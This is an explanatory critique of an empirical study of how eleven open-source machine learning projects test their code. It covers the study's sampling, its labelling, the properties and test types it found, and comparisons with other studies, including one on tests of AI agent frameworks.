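# How open-source machine learning projects are tested: the study by Moses Openja, Foutse Khomh and colleagues

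## What did the study examine, and how?

Software testing means running a program to check whether it behaves as it should. Most testing methods assume that a programmer wrote the program's rules and can therefore work out what it should produce. Machine learning (ML) undermines that assumption because an ML system derives its rules from examples. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Machine Learning in the Wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2025) studied how programmers deal with this in practice. The six authors classified by hand a sample of the tests in eleven open-source projects, whose source code anyone can read.

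Academic researchers had already proposed many techniques for testing ML, but there was little evidence on whether working programmers had adopted them. Openja, Khomh and colleagues asked which testing strategies the projects use, meaning the techniques their tests use to find faults, such as feeding in invalid input. They also asked which ML properties the tests check, meaning requirements such as correctness, efficiency or fairness. Finally, they asked which types of test the projects contain, such as unit tests, which check a single component; integration tests, which check that several components work together; and regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

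### Why learned rules are hard to test

A programmer writes the tax rate into a payroll program's code, and a tester can check a payslip with a calculator. A program that detects pedestrians in camera images gets its behaviour from patterns in the training data, including any noise and bias in the data, so it has no comparable line of code to check.

Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues describe several resulting difficulties in *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*. A tester needs an oracle, the expected result against which a test compares the actual one, but many ML outputs, such as translations or film recommendations, have no single right answer. Training also involves chance, so the same code and data can produce two different models. Developers then retrain the model on new data, which changes the baseline again. In *An Empirical Study of Testing and Release Practices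 for Machine Learning Software Systems*, Openja (2021) also lists several possible sources of faults, including the training data, the program code, the execution environment and third-party frameworks.

A good deal of the code in an ML project is ordinary code all the same, and its tests look ordinary too. The authors illustrate their method with a test case named CategoryShiftTest. The function under test takes a table of numbers and adds 3 to each of them. In simplified form, one of its tests amounts to two lines:

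```
Y = CategoryShift().fit_transform(X)
assert (Y == X + 3).all()
```

The first line runs the function on some input X. The second line is an assertion, a statement that fails the test if the program's behaviour differs from what the tester expects. The oracle here is X + 3. In this study, a test case is a group of test functions that check one piece of code under several conditions. CategoryShiftTest has five test functions. One is the function above, and three others test sparse tables (tables that consist mostly of zeros), negative numbers and text. The fifth accepts any result that agrees with the oracle to seven decimal places, which is called oracle approximation.

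Testers also classify tests by how much knowledge of the code's internals they use. In black-box testing, the tester uses none and compares the outputs for given inputs with the specification. White-box testing uses full knowledge, for instance to test every branch of a function. Grey-box testing uses partial knowledge, as when the tester knows a project's main internal modules but not every line inside them. A study that works from test code alone can have trouble telling these types apart, because the same test can be written with different levels of knowledge. For example, somebody who tests CategoryShift on a sparse table may have read the function and seen that it handles sparse tables separately, or may only know that users have such tables.

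The authors wanted to know, in addition, where in the ML workflow the tests fall. The workflow is the sequence of activities that leads from a first plan to a running product, and they adopted a version with nine activities from Microsoft:

1. Model requirements: the team decides what kind of model suits the problem.
2. Data collection.
3. Data cleaning: the team removes anomalies that would disturb training.
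4. Data labelling: somebody attaches the right answer to each record, for instance the names of the objects in an image.
5. Feature engineering: the team turns the data into the inputs that the model will use, and checks their format.
6. Model training.
7. Model evaluation, on data that the team held back from training.
8. Model deployment: the team exports the model for use elsewhere.
9. Model monitoring: the team watches whether the model still does its job in production.

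Shared configuration and utility code doesn't belong to any single activity, so it got its own category. Two of the authors assigned every test case to an activity based on the file name, the comments in the code and the project's documentation, and discussed each case until they agreed.

### From a master's thesis to a journal

The study began as Moses Openja's master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, which he completed in August 2021 under Foutse Khomh's supervision. It took more than three years to reach print. Zhen Ming (Jack) Jiang and Ahmed E. Hassan commented on the early work, Mouna Abidi helped with the labelling, and all of them became co-authors, along with Armstrong Foundjem. Canada's research council NSERC and a Quebec consortium for aerospace research funded the study through the DEEL project, whose industrial partners are the aerospace firms Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada,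 CAE and Bombardier.

A preprint followed in December 2023, a revision in July 2024 and the journal version in January 2025. The study changed considerably before journal publication.

| | Thesis (2021) | Paper (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories found in the first search | 506 | 29,972 |
| Left before the language filter | 94 | 138 |
| Systems studied | 9 | 11 |
| Test cases in the sample | 1,450 | 1,588 |
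| People who labelled testing strategies | 4 | 6 |
| ML properties identified | 20 | 16, then 17 |
| Test types identified | 11 | 13 |

Six of the nine systems in the thesis were tools for building ML, among them Ray, a framework for spreading ML work over many machines, and Autokeras, which searches automatically for a good neural network design. The researchers dropped these tools from the paper because they wanted to study systems that put a model to use. Apollo, Nupic and DeepSpeech appear in both the thesis and the paper.

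The revision was not thorough. Openja, Khomh and colleagues still refer to nine systems when they describe the selection and discuss validity, and in one place they promise data for four research questions. Their table of test types lists Nupic, Ray and Autokeras as the projects with tests of programming interfaces, but two of these are no longer in the study, and the running text names a different set. The table also gives the share of projects that use each test type, with entries such as 11%, 22%, 33%, 67% and 89%. These are ninths, and no number of projects out of eleven gives any of them. One entry even reads "0.09 (11%)", which is one eleventh followed by one ninth. At least some of the printed figures therefore seem to describe the old set of projects, or the new set divided by nine, and a reader cannot tell which. This does not affect the classification of individual tests, but it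 is a reason not to rely on any single percentage of projects.

### Eleven projects out of 29,972

The authors searched GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code, using twelve topic labels such as "machine-learning", "computer-vision" and "object-detection". They excluded forks (copies of other people's projects), archived projects and projects without an English description. This left 29,972 repositories, each holding one project's code. Openja describes what looks like the same search in the thesis but reports 506 results, and neither account explains the difference.

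Next they ranked the repositories by stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like or want to find again, and kept the top 500. These had between 2,563 and 160,398 stars. They then went through the 500 by hand. To be included, a project had to contain at least one ML model and either put it to use for somebody or host it for others. It also needed five or more test files, a year of activity and one published release. This left 138 projects.

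The last selection step is puzzling. The researchers report that they kept only projects whose tests are in Python or C/C++, and that this reduced the number from 138 to the final eleven. The filter would therefore have removed 127 projects, or 92%. Yet they chose these languages because Python is the usual language of ML and C++ is common where speed matters, so it is hard to believe that nine in ten popular ML projects write their tests in something else. The thesis has the same filter and the same steep drop, from 94 projects to nine. The researchers probably applied some further criterion, perhaps the amount of code that a small team can read, but they do not name one.

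What remained is a mixed group from four domains:

- **Computer vision.** Apollo is a platform for self-driving cars with 28 ML models inside it. Nanodet detects objects in images, and paperless-ng indexes and searches scanned documents.
- **Natural language processing (NLP).** DeepSpeech turns speech into text and can run on a device as small as a Raspberry Pi. Mycroft-core is a voice assistant. The authors count mmf here too, a framework for models that combine images and text.
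- **Recommendation.** Lightfm suggests items to users.
- **Application platforms.** Deepchem serves drug discovery, chemistry and biology. Magenta generates music and art. Nupic implements a theory of intelligence that its makers at Numenta base on the neocortex.

Requiring five test files makes sense for a study of tests, but it means the study cannot show how common testing is. Santos and Alves (2023), in *Understanding the testing culture of machine learning projects on Github*, found that 65.19% of more than 290 ML repositories used at least one testing library, so about a third used none. The eleven projects that Openja and colleagues studied are among the better-tested in the field and, because they were ranked by stars, among the more popular. The study includes no closed-source commercial systems.

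The researchers used the latest stable release of each project. Apollo, Nupic and DeepSpeech have the same release numbers in the 2025 paper as in the thesis, so their test code dates from 2021 or earlier. For at least these three projects, the paper describes how people tested ML before large language models became common software components.

### The sample

From each release, the researchers collected every file whose name begins or ends with "test" and extracted the test cases. This naming rule follows earlier studies and is sensible, but it misses checks in other files, such as a script that evaluates a model before each release. Test cases are also counted a little unevenly, because five test functions inside one class count as one test case, as in CategoryShiftTest, while five free-standing test functions count as five.

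There were too many test cases to read them all, so the authors drew a random sample from each project, large enough for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of five percentage points. Deepchem shows how this works. It has 828 test cases. The standard formula starts from the sample that a very large population would need:

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.05 is the margin, and 0.5 is the share that is hardest to estimate, so the formula errs on the side of a larger sample. A correction then allows for the limited number of cases:

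n = 384 / (1 + 383/828) ≈ 263

The researchers sampled 263 of the 828 test cases. If 30% of the sampled cases use a given strategy, the share among all 828 is very probably between 25% and 35%. Across all projects, the samples total 1,588 test cases.

That margin is good enough for common strategies but not for rare ones. If four of deepchem's 828 test cases checked for something unusual, a random sample of 263 would miss all four about 22% of the time. A project may therefore contain kinds of tests that the study did not find in it.

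More importantly, the margin of error applies only within each project. It measures how well 263 test cases represent deepchem, but not how well the eleven projects represent ML projects in general, because the researchers did not choose the projects at random. They took the most popular ones and then filtered them heavily. Cannavale and colleagues also object that so small a sample makes it difficult to judge how widespread any practice is. Averaging adds to the problem, because the researchers compute a strategy's share in each project and then take the mean, which gives every project the same weight however many tests it contains. A strategy that makes up 11% of the tests in one project and appears nowhere else comes out as 1% overall. With only eleven projects, replacing one or two could change such figures a lot.

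The sample covers tests of all kinds in ML projects, and many of them have nothing to do with learning. A test of paperless-ng may check that an upload works, and one of Apollo's checks that a thread (a strand of a program that runs alongside others) starts and stops properly. When Cannavale and colleagues searched open-source repositories for ML tests, they inspected 376 of the files that an automatic search had flagged as candidates, and judged that only 48 were ML tests. Openja and colleagues don't separate ML tests from other tests. That suits their purpose, since an ML product can fail through its ordinary code as easily as through its model, but it means their percentages of "tests" include tests of ordinary code.

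### The labelling

There was no existing list of testing strategies to work from, so the researchers used open coding, a social science method in which people label material by hand and then group the labels into categories that emerge from it. The first four authors, a graduate student and a research professional with a doctorate labelled the test cases by strategy. Openja labelled 800 of the 1,588 test cases, and the other five shared the remaining 788.

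Each labeller read the test code alongside the project's documentation and wrote short descriptions of what the test does. Assertions were the best clue. The team searched for them with text patterns and then checked by hand, which turned up custom assertions such as DeepSpeech's SLOPPY_CHECK_CLOSE, a looser variant of a standard check that two numbers are nearly equal. The team then pooled the labels and reviewed them together, regrouping them until they had a hierarchy. Three expert co-authors sorted the strategies into white-box, grey-box and black-box.

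The labellers followed the same procedure for ML properties but relied more on outside sources. They started from eight properties in an earlier review of the research literature and consulted two international standards, one on software quality and one on the testing of AI-based systems. A test could have several labels, so shares can add up to more than 100%. In CategoryShiftTest, for example, the function for sparse tables counts as a test of correctness, consistency and validity.

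Test types were easier to classify in part because some projects sort their tests into folders with names like "unit" or "integration", and the researchers adopted those names. Where projects didn't do this, the researchers classified each test file by its goal. For instance, a file full of print statements instead of assertions would probably count as a manual test.

Openja and colleagues write that they settled every disagreement over labels by discussion, with an additional expert for the conflicts. It is unclear how closely another team's labels would have matched theirs, because they report no agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people choose the same label beyond what chance would produce. They could not have calculated one from the first labels anyway, since the labellers worked on separate batches before the joint review, and one person produced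 half of those labels.

Cannavale and colleagues used a language model to identify the dominant testing strategy in each of about 2,000 test files, and two of the researchers compared its choices with their own judgement on 35 of them. They agreed with the model in 17 cases, or 48.6%, and considered both labels plausible in the other 18. For example, one test checked the internal weights of a model after an update. The researchers classified it as white-box testing because it looks inside the model, while the language model classified it as rule-based checking because the weights had to follow a formula. The agreement figure does not apply directly to the study by Openja and colleagues, who allowed several labels per test. But it suggests that how a test is classified depends a good deal on who classifies it, and that a difference of a few percentage points between two similar categories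 means little.

Openja, Khomh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed rare kinds of test cases or assertions, but they expect the effect to be minor. They also acknowledge that a handful of systems cannot cover every domain and that the findings may not hold for other programming languages, and they plan to add Java or Go. To address the risk of bias, they cite the labellers' experience, the standards behind their categories and a public replication package with the raw and processed data, which would let readers relabel the tests and compare. They do not discuss the steep drop at the language filter or the lack of a figure for agreement between labellers. They have not yet talked to the people who wrote the tests, though they plan to, so every statement about what a test is for rests on the labellers' reading of the code.

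## Which properties and levels are tested, and what is missing?

Openja and colleagues found tests of 17 ML properties, but most tests concern only a few of them. At least 90% of the projects test correctness, consistency, efficiency and what the authors call "data poisoning". Tests of fairness, security and privacy, compatibility, timeliness and uncertainty are much less common, and some projects have none.

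In *Studying the Practices of Testing Machine Learning Software in the Wild*, the first version of the paper, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) listed these properties, without data poisoning:

| Property | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The output matches the expected one |
| Consistency | Repeating or reloading something gives the same result |
| Validity | Data have the right type, format and range |
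| Robustness | The code copes with noisy, missing or invalid input |
| Efficiency | Running time and use of computing resources |
| Scalability | The system handles more data or more machines |
| Concurrency and parallelism | Tasks that run side by side don't disturb each other |
| Compatibility and portability | The software works on other platforms and with older code |
| Uniqueness | There are no duplicate records |
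| Timeliness | Data are recent enough to use |
| Data relation | Variables in the data relate to each other as they should |
| Data integration and integrity | Data from several sources combine correctly |
| Uncertainty | The system measures how sure it is of an answer |
| Anomaly | The system spots unusual data or unreliable training |
| Security and privacy | Only the right people and programs can reach the data |
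| Bias and fairness | Mostly technical kinds of bias, as explained below |

Correctness makes up between 31% and 36% of the tested properties in each of the four domains. Much of this is ordinary program correctness. For example, one test in Apollo, a self-driving car project, builds the polynomial 1 + 2x² + 3x³ + 5x⁵ and checks that its value at x = 1 is 11, to within a millionth. A self-driving car needs correct arithmetic, but the same test could appear in a program without any ML.

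Consistency tests can be just as simple. A test in lightfm copies the settings of one recommendation model into another and checks that the two sets match. A test in nupic saves an encoder (a component that turns numbers into a form the algorithm can use) to a file, loads it and checks that the original and the loaded copy encode the number 7 the same way.

### What the labels cover

Paperless-ng has the highest share of security and privacy tests, at 6.5%, which makes sense because it stores people's scanned documents. Its tests check, for instance, that it catches malformed data before storing them, detects phishing mail, encrypts data and controls who can open what. Apollo follows with 1.6%. One of its tests checks that a user can fetch only the data allocated to a given channel, and another checks an encryption function. The shares in nupic, mycroft-core, deepchem and DeepSpeech run from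 1.4% down to 0.3%. The authors write that five of the eleven projects, fewer than half, have such tests, but they name these six, which is more than half.

These are all examples of ordinary software security. The authors define security more broadly, to include attacks that manipulate an input so that the model gets it wrong, but the study reports no security tests that attack a model. Nearly half of the security tests belong to data collection and data cleaning, and none belong to the training, evaluation or deployment of a model.

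The first version of the paper also counts bug reports that involved the tested code. In paperless-ng, 23 of 79 reports (29%) concerned security and privacy. This suggests that a 6.5% share of tests may be low even for the project that tests security most, though a share of bug reports is not directly comparable with a share of tests, and developers may add tests only after a bug has appeared.

The smallest percentages represent very few tests. Magenta's share for bias and fairness is 0.3%, which would be about half a test case out of the 164 sampled. The percentages are therefore probably shares of all the property labels in a project, since one test can have several labels. Magenta's 0.3% may be a single label.

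"Bias and fairness" is the most misleading name on the list. The authors explain it in the usual way: a model is unfair if its decisions are skewed towards a particular group of people, defined for instance by sex, race or age. They put the share of such tests at 6% for recommenders and 3.9% for computer vision (5% in another place). In the first version they suggest that social pressure may explain why these domains pay more attention to fairness than NLP does. But the tests they describe are about other things:

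- Some check for overfitting, which means that a model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. The authors count this as "inductive bias", a term for the assumptions with which a learning method generalises from examples. They found such tests most often in deepchem, whose 6.3% is the highest share of any project. Deepchem's subject is molecules and materials.
- Some switch bias parameters on or off. These are constants that the layers of a neural network add to their sums, and they share only a name with prejudice.
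- Nanodet, with 5.9%, has a method for deciding which label each part of an image should get during training.
- Others concern filter pruning, in which a developer removes parts of an image-recognition network to make it smaller.

None of these compares how a model treats different groups of people. The authors mention "classification fairness" in a list of examples without describing a test of it, but their review of earlier research includes an example of what one could look like. Galhotra and others changed only a sensitive attribute of an input, such as a person's sex, and checked whether the model's output changed. The researchers tried this on 20 real-world systems and concluded that developers can easily introduce discrimination even when they design for fairness.

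About 57% of the bias tests belong to model training and none to data collection or data cleaning, where a team could notice that some group is missing from the data. The figures of 6% and 3.9% therefore don't measure how often projects test for discrimination, and social pressure is a poor explanation for tests of filter pruning. The recommender figure also conflicts with the one for Lightfm, which the authors give as 3.8%. Lightfm is the only recommender among the eleven projects, so the two figures should be equal.

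The revised paper uses "data poisoning" more broadly than security researchers do. They use the term for an attack in which somebody plants corrupted records in the training data, but the paper's label also covers tolerance of faulty training data. It replaces robustness and data validity, which were in the first version's list of widely tested properties. A typical robustness test from that version comes from DeepSpeech, which needs clean transcripts of recorded speech to learn from. The test checks that the program rejects the sentence "this is a 1 2 3 test", which guards against sloppy transcripts rather than deliberate attacks. The 90% figure for data poisoning therefore doesn't show that 90% of the projects test their defences against poisoning attacks.

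The other patchy properties have names that fit their tests better. For timeliness, an Apollo test adds a second radar reading 0.7 seconds after the first and checks that the program keeps only one of them. Uncertainty tests make up 1.9% of the tested properties in computer vision and 0.3% in application platforms, and the other two domains have none. No uncertainty tests belong to deployment or monitoring, although flagging a model's uncertain predictions matters most when a product is in use.

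### The test pyramid

Tests also differ in how much of the system they cover. The usual guide is the test pyramid, which Mike Cohn introduced for ordinary software and Sato and others adapted to ML. It recommends many tests of single components, which need few resources and form the broad base, and few tests of the whole product, which sit near the top. Openja and colleagues combined this pyramid with the levels in *Testing machine learning based systems*, a 2020 research review by Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues that added input tests and model tests to the traditional levels.

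| Test type | What it checks | Average share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A single component | 29.2% |
| Model | The ML model by itself | 27% |
| Input | The data for training and prediction | 18.4% |
| System | The complete system | 8.3% |
| Integration | Several components together | 6.1% |
| API | The interface that other programs use | 4.1% |
| Regression | A change has not broken anything | 2.2% |
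| Performance or "blob" | Speed and memory, often with large blocks of binary data | 1.6% |
| Exploratory | Whatever a tester decides to try out | 1.3% |
| Compatibility | Other platforms, languages and versions | 0.9% |
| Thread | Tasks that run side by side | 0.4% |
| End-to-end | The whole product, as a user would use it | about 0% |

The remaining half a percent is split between sanity tests, which quickly check that a new build is worth testing further, and periodic validation, which checks at intervals that a model still meets its requirements. That makes 14 types, although the authors count 13. Their table of test types leaves out system tests, which make up 8.3% according to their text. A total of 14 also fits their remark that nupic has 86% of the types, since 12 out of 14 is 86%.

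The authors conclude that developers don't follow the test pyramid, or that the pyramid itself is inaccurate. On average, though, the shares of tests at each level look much like a pyramid, with unit tests at the bottom and almost nothing at the top. Individual projects depart from it. In DeepSpeech, for example, 31% of the tests are input tests, only 10.7% are unit tests, and 13.9% are regression tests, which is far above the average for regression tests. An automated test of some of DeepSpeech's core algorithms runs 25 times for every update.

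The most striking gap is the near absence of end-to-end tests. Nupic has some, but they make up only 0.3% of its tests. In the example given in the study, the test creates a random dataset, trains a network on it and checks that the network classifies correctly. This covers the steps from data to prediction, but not how a user would interact with a product.

Other low figures may result from the study's method. Testers do exploratory testing on the spot, without writing tests in advance, so a study of test files can find only traces of it, such as print statements. The authors found no contract tests in any project. These tests record the messages between two services so that developers can test each service without the other, and they are most useful when separate teams maintain the services. Several of the eleven projects are libraries or single programs, so they may have little need for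 contract tests.

Openja and colleagues describe five of the test types as newly observed: regression, sanity, thread and blob tests, and periodic validation. These are new only in that neither the ML pyramid nor the review by Riccio and colleagues includes them. Regression testing, for example, is a standard part of software engineering, and the authors refer developers to existing techniques for choosing which regression tests to run.

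It is less clear how many projects use each type. The table gives 33% of projects as having integration tests, but the text gives at least 90%. The 33% is probably left over from the earlier set of nine projects. It can't be right for the eleven, because the authors report integration tests in all four domains, so at least four projects (36%) must have them. I can't tell from the paper whether the true number is four or ten.

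### Techniques from research

Researchers have proposed more ambitious ML testing methods than most of these tests use. Ben Braiek and Khomh reviewed those methods in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* in 2018. Two years later, Riccio and colleagues reviewed 70 studies and found that the most active research was on generating test inputs automatically and creating oracles. Four techniques from this literature are worth comparing with practice.

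Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and counts how many of them make a test fail:

mutation score = faults detected / faults planted

For ML, a tool called DeepMutation can also plant faults in the training data, or directly in a trained model, which saves retraining time.

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding a little noise to a picture of a handwritten 5 should not stop the model from reading it as a 5. This works without an oracle, because the tester needs to know only how the two outputs should relate. DeepTest applied the idea to self-driving cars by adding rain, fog and blur to pictures of roads. Other researchers objected that these effects don't look like real weather, and built a tool that generates more realistic snow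 and rain.

Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's units that a set of tests activates. Its inventors modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Riccio and colleagues explain that code coverage is of little use for a model because the code is often just a series of calls to a library, and a single input may run all of it. Sun and others soon raised a similar objection to neuron coverage. They showed that 25 random pictures could activate nearly all the neurons in a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and argued that tests can reach full coverage and still miss many errors.

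Adversarial testing looks for tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, that make a model give a wrong answer. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that the altered inputs may not represent the inputs the model will receive in real use.

Openja and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 strategies, none of which is mutation testing, metamorphic testing or neuron coverage. The closest thing to adversarial testing is probably a robustness test in nupic that adds noise to the input, but noise is a much milder challenge than a change chosen to fool the model.

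The study didn't find mutation testing or neuron coverage, but this is hardly evidence that the projects don't use them. A mutation tool runs the existing tests on altered copies of the program and leaves the test files unchanged. A tool can likewise calculate neuron coverage after a test run. The researchers read only the test files and did not search for each technique by name, so they could have missed even regular use of either one.

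Metamorphic testing is more likely to be visible in the test code, since somebody has to write down how the two outputs should relate. But if a test compares a model's answers to a clean and a noisy picture and allows a small difference, someone who labels tests by their assertions may well call it oracle approximation instead.

The study by Openja and colleagues seems to classify some differential testing under another name. In differential testing, a tester gives the same inputs to two programs that should behave alike and looks for disagreements. Ben Braiek and Khomh include it in their 2018 review, and DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, is based on it. Nupic has a test of this kind, which runs the Python and C++ versions of an algorithm side by side on random data, but Openja and colleagues present it as an example of compatibility. The same could easily happen with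 property-based testing, which checks that results obey a rule derived from theory. For example, the 2018 review includes the rule that the probabilities a classifier gives must add up to one. In the later study, such a check might count as a test of correctness or of the range of values.

On the other hand, the labellers knew the research. They had prepared by reading the literature on testing strategies, and Khomh had co-written the 2018 review, which explains metamorphic testing. They would probably have noticed if metamorphic tests had been common among the 1,588 test cases, so such tests were probably rare in these projects, at least in a recognisable form. For mutation testing and neuron coverage, another possible explanation is that developers had had little time to adopt them. At least three of the projects have test code from 2021 or earlier, when DeepXplore and DeepMutation were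 only a few years old. That doesn't explain the lack of metamorphic testing, which Murphy and others had applied to ML in 2008.

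## Do the recommendations follow, and do other studies agree?

Openja and colleagues conclude that developers do not test ML systems thoroughly, and they give advice to five groups:

- Engineers should use more varied strategies, particularly grey-box and white-box ones. They should also test neglected properties such as fairness and security.
- Testers should concentrate on strategies that most of the projects use, such as oracle approximation, and adapt their choice to their domain.
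- Tool builders should make the various strategies easier to apply and support the needs of each domain.
- Researchers should measure how well the strategies work and find better ways to test the neglected properties.
- University teachers should cover testing in ML courses and encourage research that brings ML practitioners, software engineers and testers together.

The advice to teachers and researchers hardly depends on the data. ML students would benefit from learning about testing regardless of what the eleven projects do. The argument for the advice to engineers and testers, which does depend on the data, is weaker.

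### Common tests and effective tests

Openja, Khomh and colleagues recommend grey-box and white-box strategies because these have "shown dominance in identifying software bugs", but they counted tests, not the bugs they found. About 69% of the tests use a grey-box strategy, so developers evidently write such tests often, but a test that has never failed counts as much as one that has caught twenty bugs. The figure also depends on how the experts classified the strategies. They put negative testing, which feeds a program invalid input, under grey-box, although a tester can do this without knowing anything about the code.

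The advice to testers has a similar problem, because a strategy's popularity among ML projects is a poor reason to copy it if those projects are as poorly tested as Openja and colleagues believe.

The authors cite earlier research which found that negative tests can detect more defects than tests with valid input. They have no comparable evidence for most of the other strategies, and they ask other researchers to study which ones are effective.

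Zhu and others did this for one technique in ordinary software. They studied mock assertions, which replace a component such as a database with a stand-in and check that the program calls it correctly. They found that other kinds of assertion missed half of the defects that mock assertions detected, according to *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). A technique can therefore be worth using because it finds bugs that more common techniques miss, which counting tests cannot show.

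Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, came a little closer to this for deep learning, the branch of ML that uses neural networks with many layers. They paired known kinds of fault with unit tests that could catch them. In one example, a program built to predict match results always reported an error of zero and an accuracy of 100%. The network had a single output, and its last step, softmax, rescales the outputs so that they add up to one. The single output was therefore always one, and the error calculated from it was always zero. The program never crashed, but a unit test requiring an error above zero would have exposed the fault. The pairings are a useful guide to what one could test, but the researchers chose them by judgement and did not measure how many faults each kind of test catches.

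### Uneven testing

Openja and colleagues also treat uneven testing as a gap. In each domain, four of the 15 strategies account for more than half of the tests, and about 36% of testing concerns model training and feature engineering. They therefore call for strategies to be applied uniformly throughout the workflow. That is hard to do while also following their advice, in the same discussion, to avoid a one-size-fits-all approach and choose strategies that suit each system.

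The study's own results support the view that different projects need different tests. Only one of the eleven projects, Microsoft's quantitative investment platform qlib, uses backtesting, which runs a trading strategy on past market data to see how it would have performed. Openja and colleagues say this is unsurprising, and a speech recogniser like DeepSpeech is no worse for lacking such tests. The properties a project needs to test also depend on what it does. For example, a program that generates music needs fewer privacy tests than one that stores people's letters.

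A project has a testing gap only if it lacks a test it needs. The security bug reports for paperless-ng are better evidence of such a gap than a low percentage of tests with a given label, especially a label as broad as "bias and fairness".

The advice to adapt testing to a project's domain is sensible, but the study has only two or three projects in each domain. For instance, Openja, Khomh and colleagues write that API tests matter more in computer vision because these systems often need to connect to outside services. The only computer vision project in which they report API tests is paperless-ng, whose interface lets other programs manage documents and tags. That project is weak evidence about testing software for self-driving cars or object detection.

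Openja and colleagues also report that recommenders use few statistical tests, but they base this on 101 sampled test cases from two projects, lightfm and qlib. They class qlib as a recommender, although it manages investments. Even a reliable difference between domains would only show what developers do now. To decide whether a recommender needs more statistical tests, a tester would have to find out whether those tests find bugs.

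### Testing outside the test files

Developers may also test outside the files the study covered, for instance by running evaluation scripts or monitoring a model in production. Openja and colleagues themselves describe a monitoring service that compares a model's predictions with live data every day, week or month, and starts retraining if performance has shifted significantly. A company may well keep such a service out of its public repository. The authors found few tests for deployment and monitoring in the eleven projects, but that is weak evidence that developers neglect those activities.

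In *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected 87 survey responses from practitioners and interviewed seven senior practitioners from well-known IT companies. Practitioners judged test results mainly by metrics, combined with qualitative methods based on their own experience, so a study of assertions would miss much of this evaluation.

The practitioners also described two problems in running tests. The components of an ML system are so entangled that they are hard to test separately, and a new version of a model can perform worse than the old one. The second problem makes the small share of regression tests in the eleven projects look more worrying, unless their developers compare model versions in some other way.

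The survey is limited because it records only what people say they do. It also predates the widespread use of large language models in software, so it is a better guide to past industry practice than to current practice.

### How many projects have tests

Unlike Openja and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not require projects to have tests. They collected 9,129 deep learning projects from Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their code. All used TensorFlow, Google's ML library, and dated from after 2017. They found no unit tests in 68% of the projects.

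Even this may overstate how well the projects are tested. A project counted as tested if it had a Python file with "test" anywhere in its name or path, which could include a script that only measures a model's accuracy on test data. The researchers examined 363 tested projects more closely, and 56% of them had tests associated with less than 30% of their files.

Ali, Riganelli and Mariani (2024), in *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems*, found tests in 77% of their 300 deep learning projects, almost the opposite figure. Much of the difference comes from the samples. They took the 100 projects with the most stars for each of three ML libraries, and left out tutorials, abandoned projects and projects with fewer than 100 recorded changes. Many of the projects on Papers With Code, by contrast, are code that researchers released with a paper and may never have touched again. Santos and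 Alves's figure of 65% lies between the two.

Ali and colleagues also looked for tests of the model itself and found them in 128 of the 232 projects with tests, or 55%. Openja and colleagues found model tests in every project. Part of this difference is probably due to method, since Ali's team relied heavily on names such as "model_test" and "test_training", whereas Openja's team read the code. Both studies found that developers rarely write security tests. Ali's team could identify them in only four of its 300 projects.

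Whether testing pays off is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues examined 76,105 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.8% of those that included unit tests and 74.4% of those that did not. The researchers give an odds ratio of 1.113, but this is one acceptance rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is larger:

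(0.828 / 0.172) / (0.744 / 0.256) ≈ 1.66

The difference is real, but the tests may not have caused it. Contributors who write tests may also write better code, and some maintainers insist on tests before they accept a change. The comparison also doesn't show which kinds of test are worth writing.

### Tests of AI agents

The most detailed comparison with newer software comes from Hasan and colleagues, in a paper revised in April 2026. They studied AI agents, programs in which a large language model decides what to do next and calls tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Ahmed E. Hassan co-wrote both studies, and the two people who classified the agent tests read the earlier paper before they began. The new study is therefore more a continuation of the earlier one than an independent check.

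The researchers searched GitHub in June 2025 and selected 39 frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, and 439 applications built on such frameworks. They analysed 377 of the frameworks' 15,964 test functions and 382 of the applications' 110,891. They sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, and ten applications held about 70% of all the application tests. Roughly 267 of the 382 must therefore come from those ten, which leaves about 115 for the other 429 applications. Openja's team gave every project the same weight, so the averages in the two studies measure slightly different things.

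The researchers identified which component each test checked. Tools, databases, data processors and similar resources accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. The component that contains the language model, which they call the "plan body", accounted for about 5% in each (18 and 19 tests). Prompts, the written instructions to the model, accounted for about 1%, or about four tests in each sample.

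Hasan and colleagues illustrate the danger of neglecting prompts with an invented smart-home agent. When a user says it is too dark to read, the agent turns on the lights. The language model's supplier then updates the model without notice, and the agent starts asking whether the user would like a lamp on instead. A test that replaces the model with a fixed answer would still pass. They recommend keeping a set of prompts with acceptable answers and running them against every new version of the model. This advice follows from how agents work and would be sound even if the true share of prompt tests were 3%.

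Their broader conclusion, that there is an "inversion" of testing, needs more care. They say agent developers test the predictable parts around the model, while developers of traditional ML systems spend 24–30% of their testing on the model itself. They credit this range to Openja and colleagues. It probably refers to the share of model tests, which averages 27%.

That 27% is the share of a test type, whereas the 5% is the share of a component. The model tests include checks of a model's architecture and training, which developers need because they build and train the model themselves. Most developers of agents use a model that another company has trained, so they have no architecture or training process to test. The share of model tests would therefore fall even if developers cared as much about the model as before.

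The other half of the contrast is also less clear. In their summary, Hasan and colleagues write that predictable components like tools and workflows take up over 70% of testing. Their detailed results give 65% for frameworks and 75.6% for applications, an average of about 70%. But these figures cover four groups of components, and one of them, "observable property", includes the text and code that agents produce, which are not predictable because they come from a language model.

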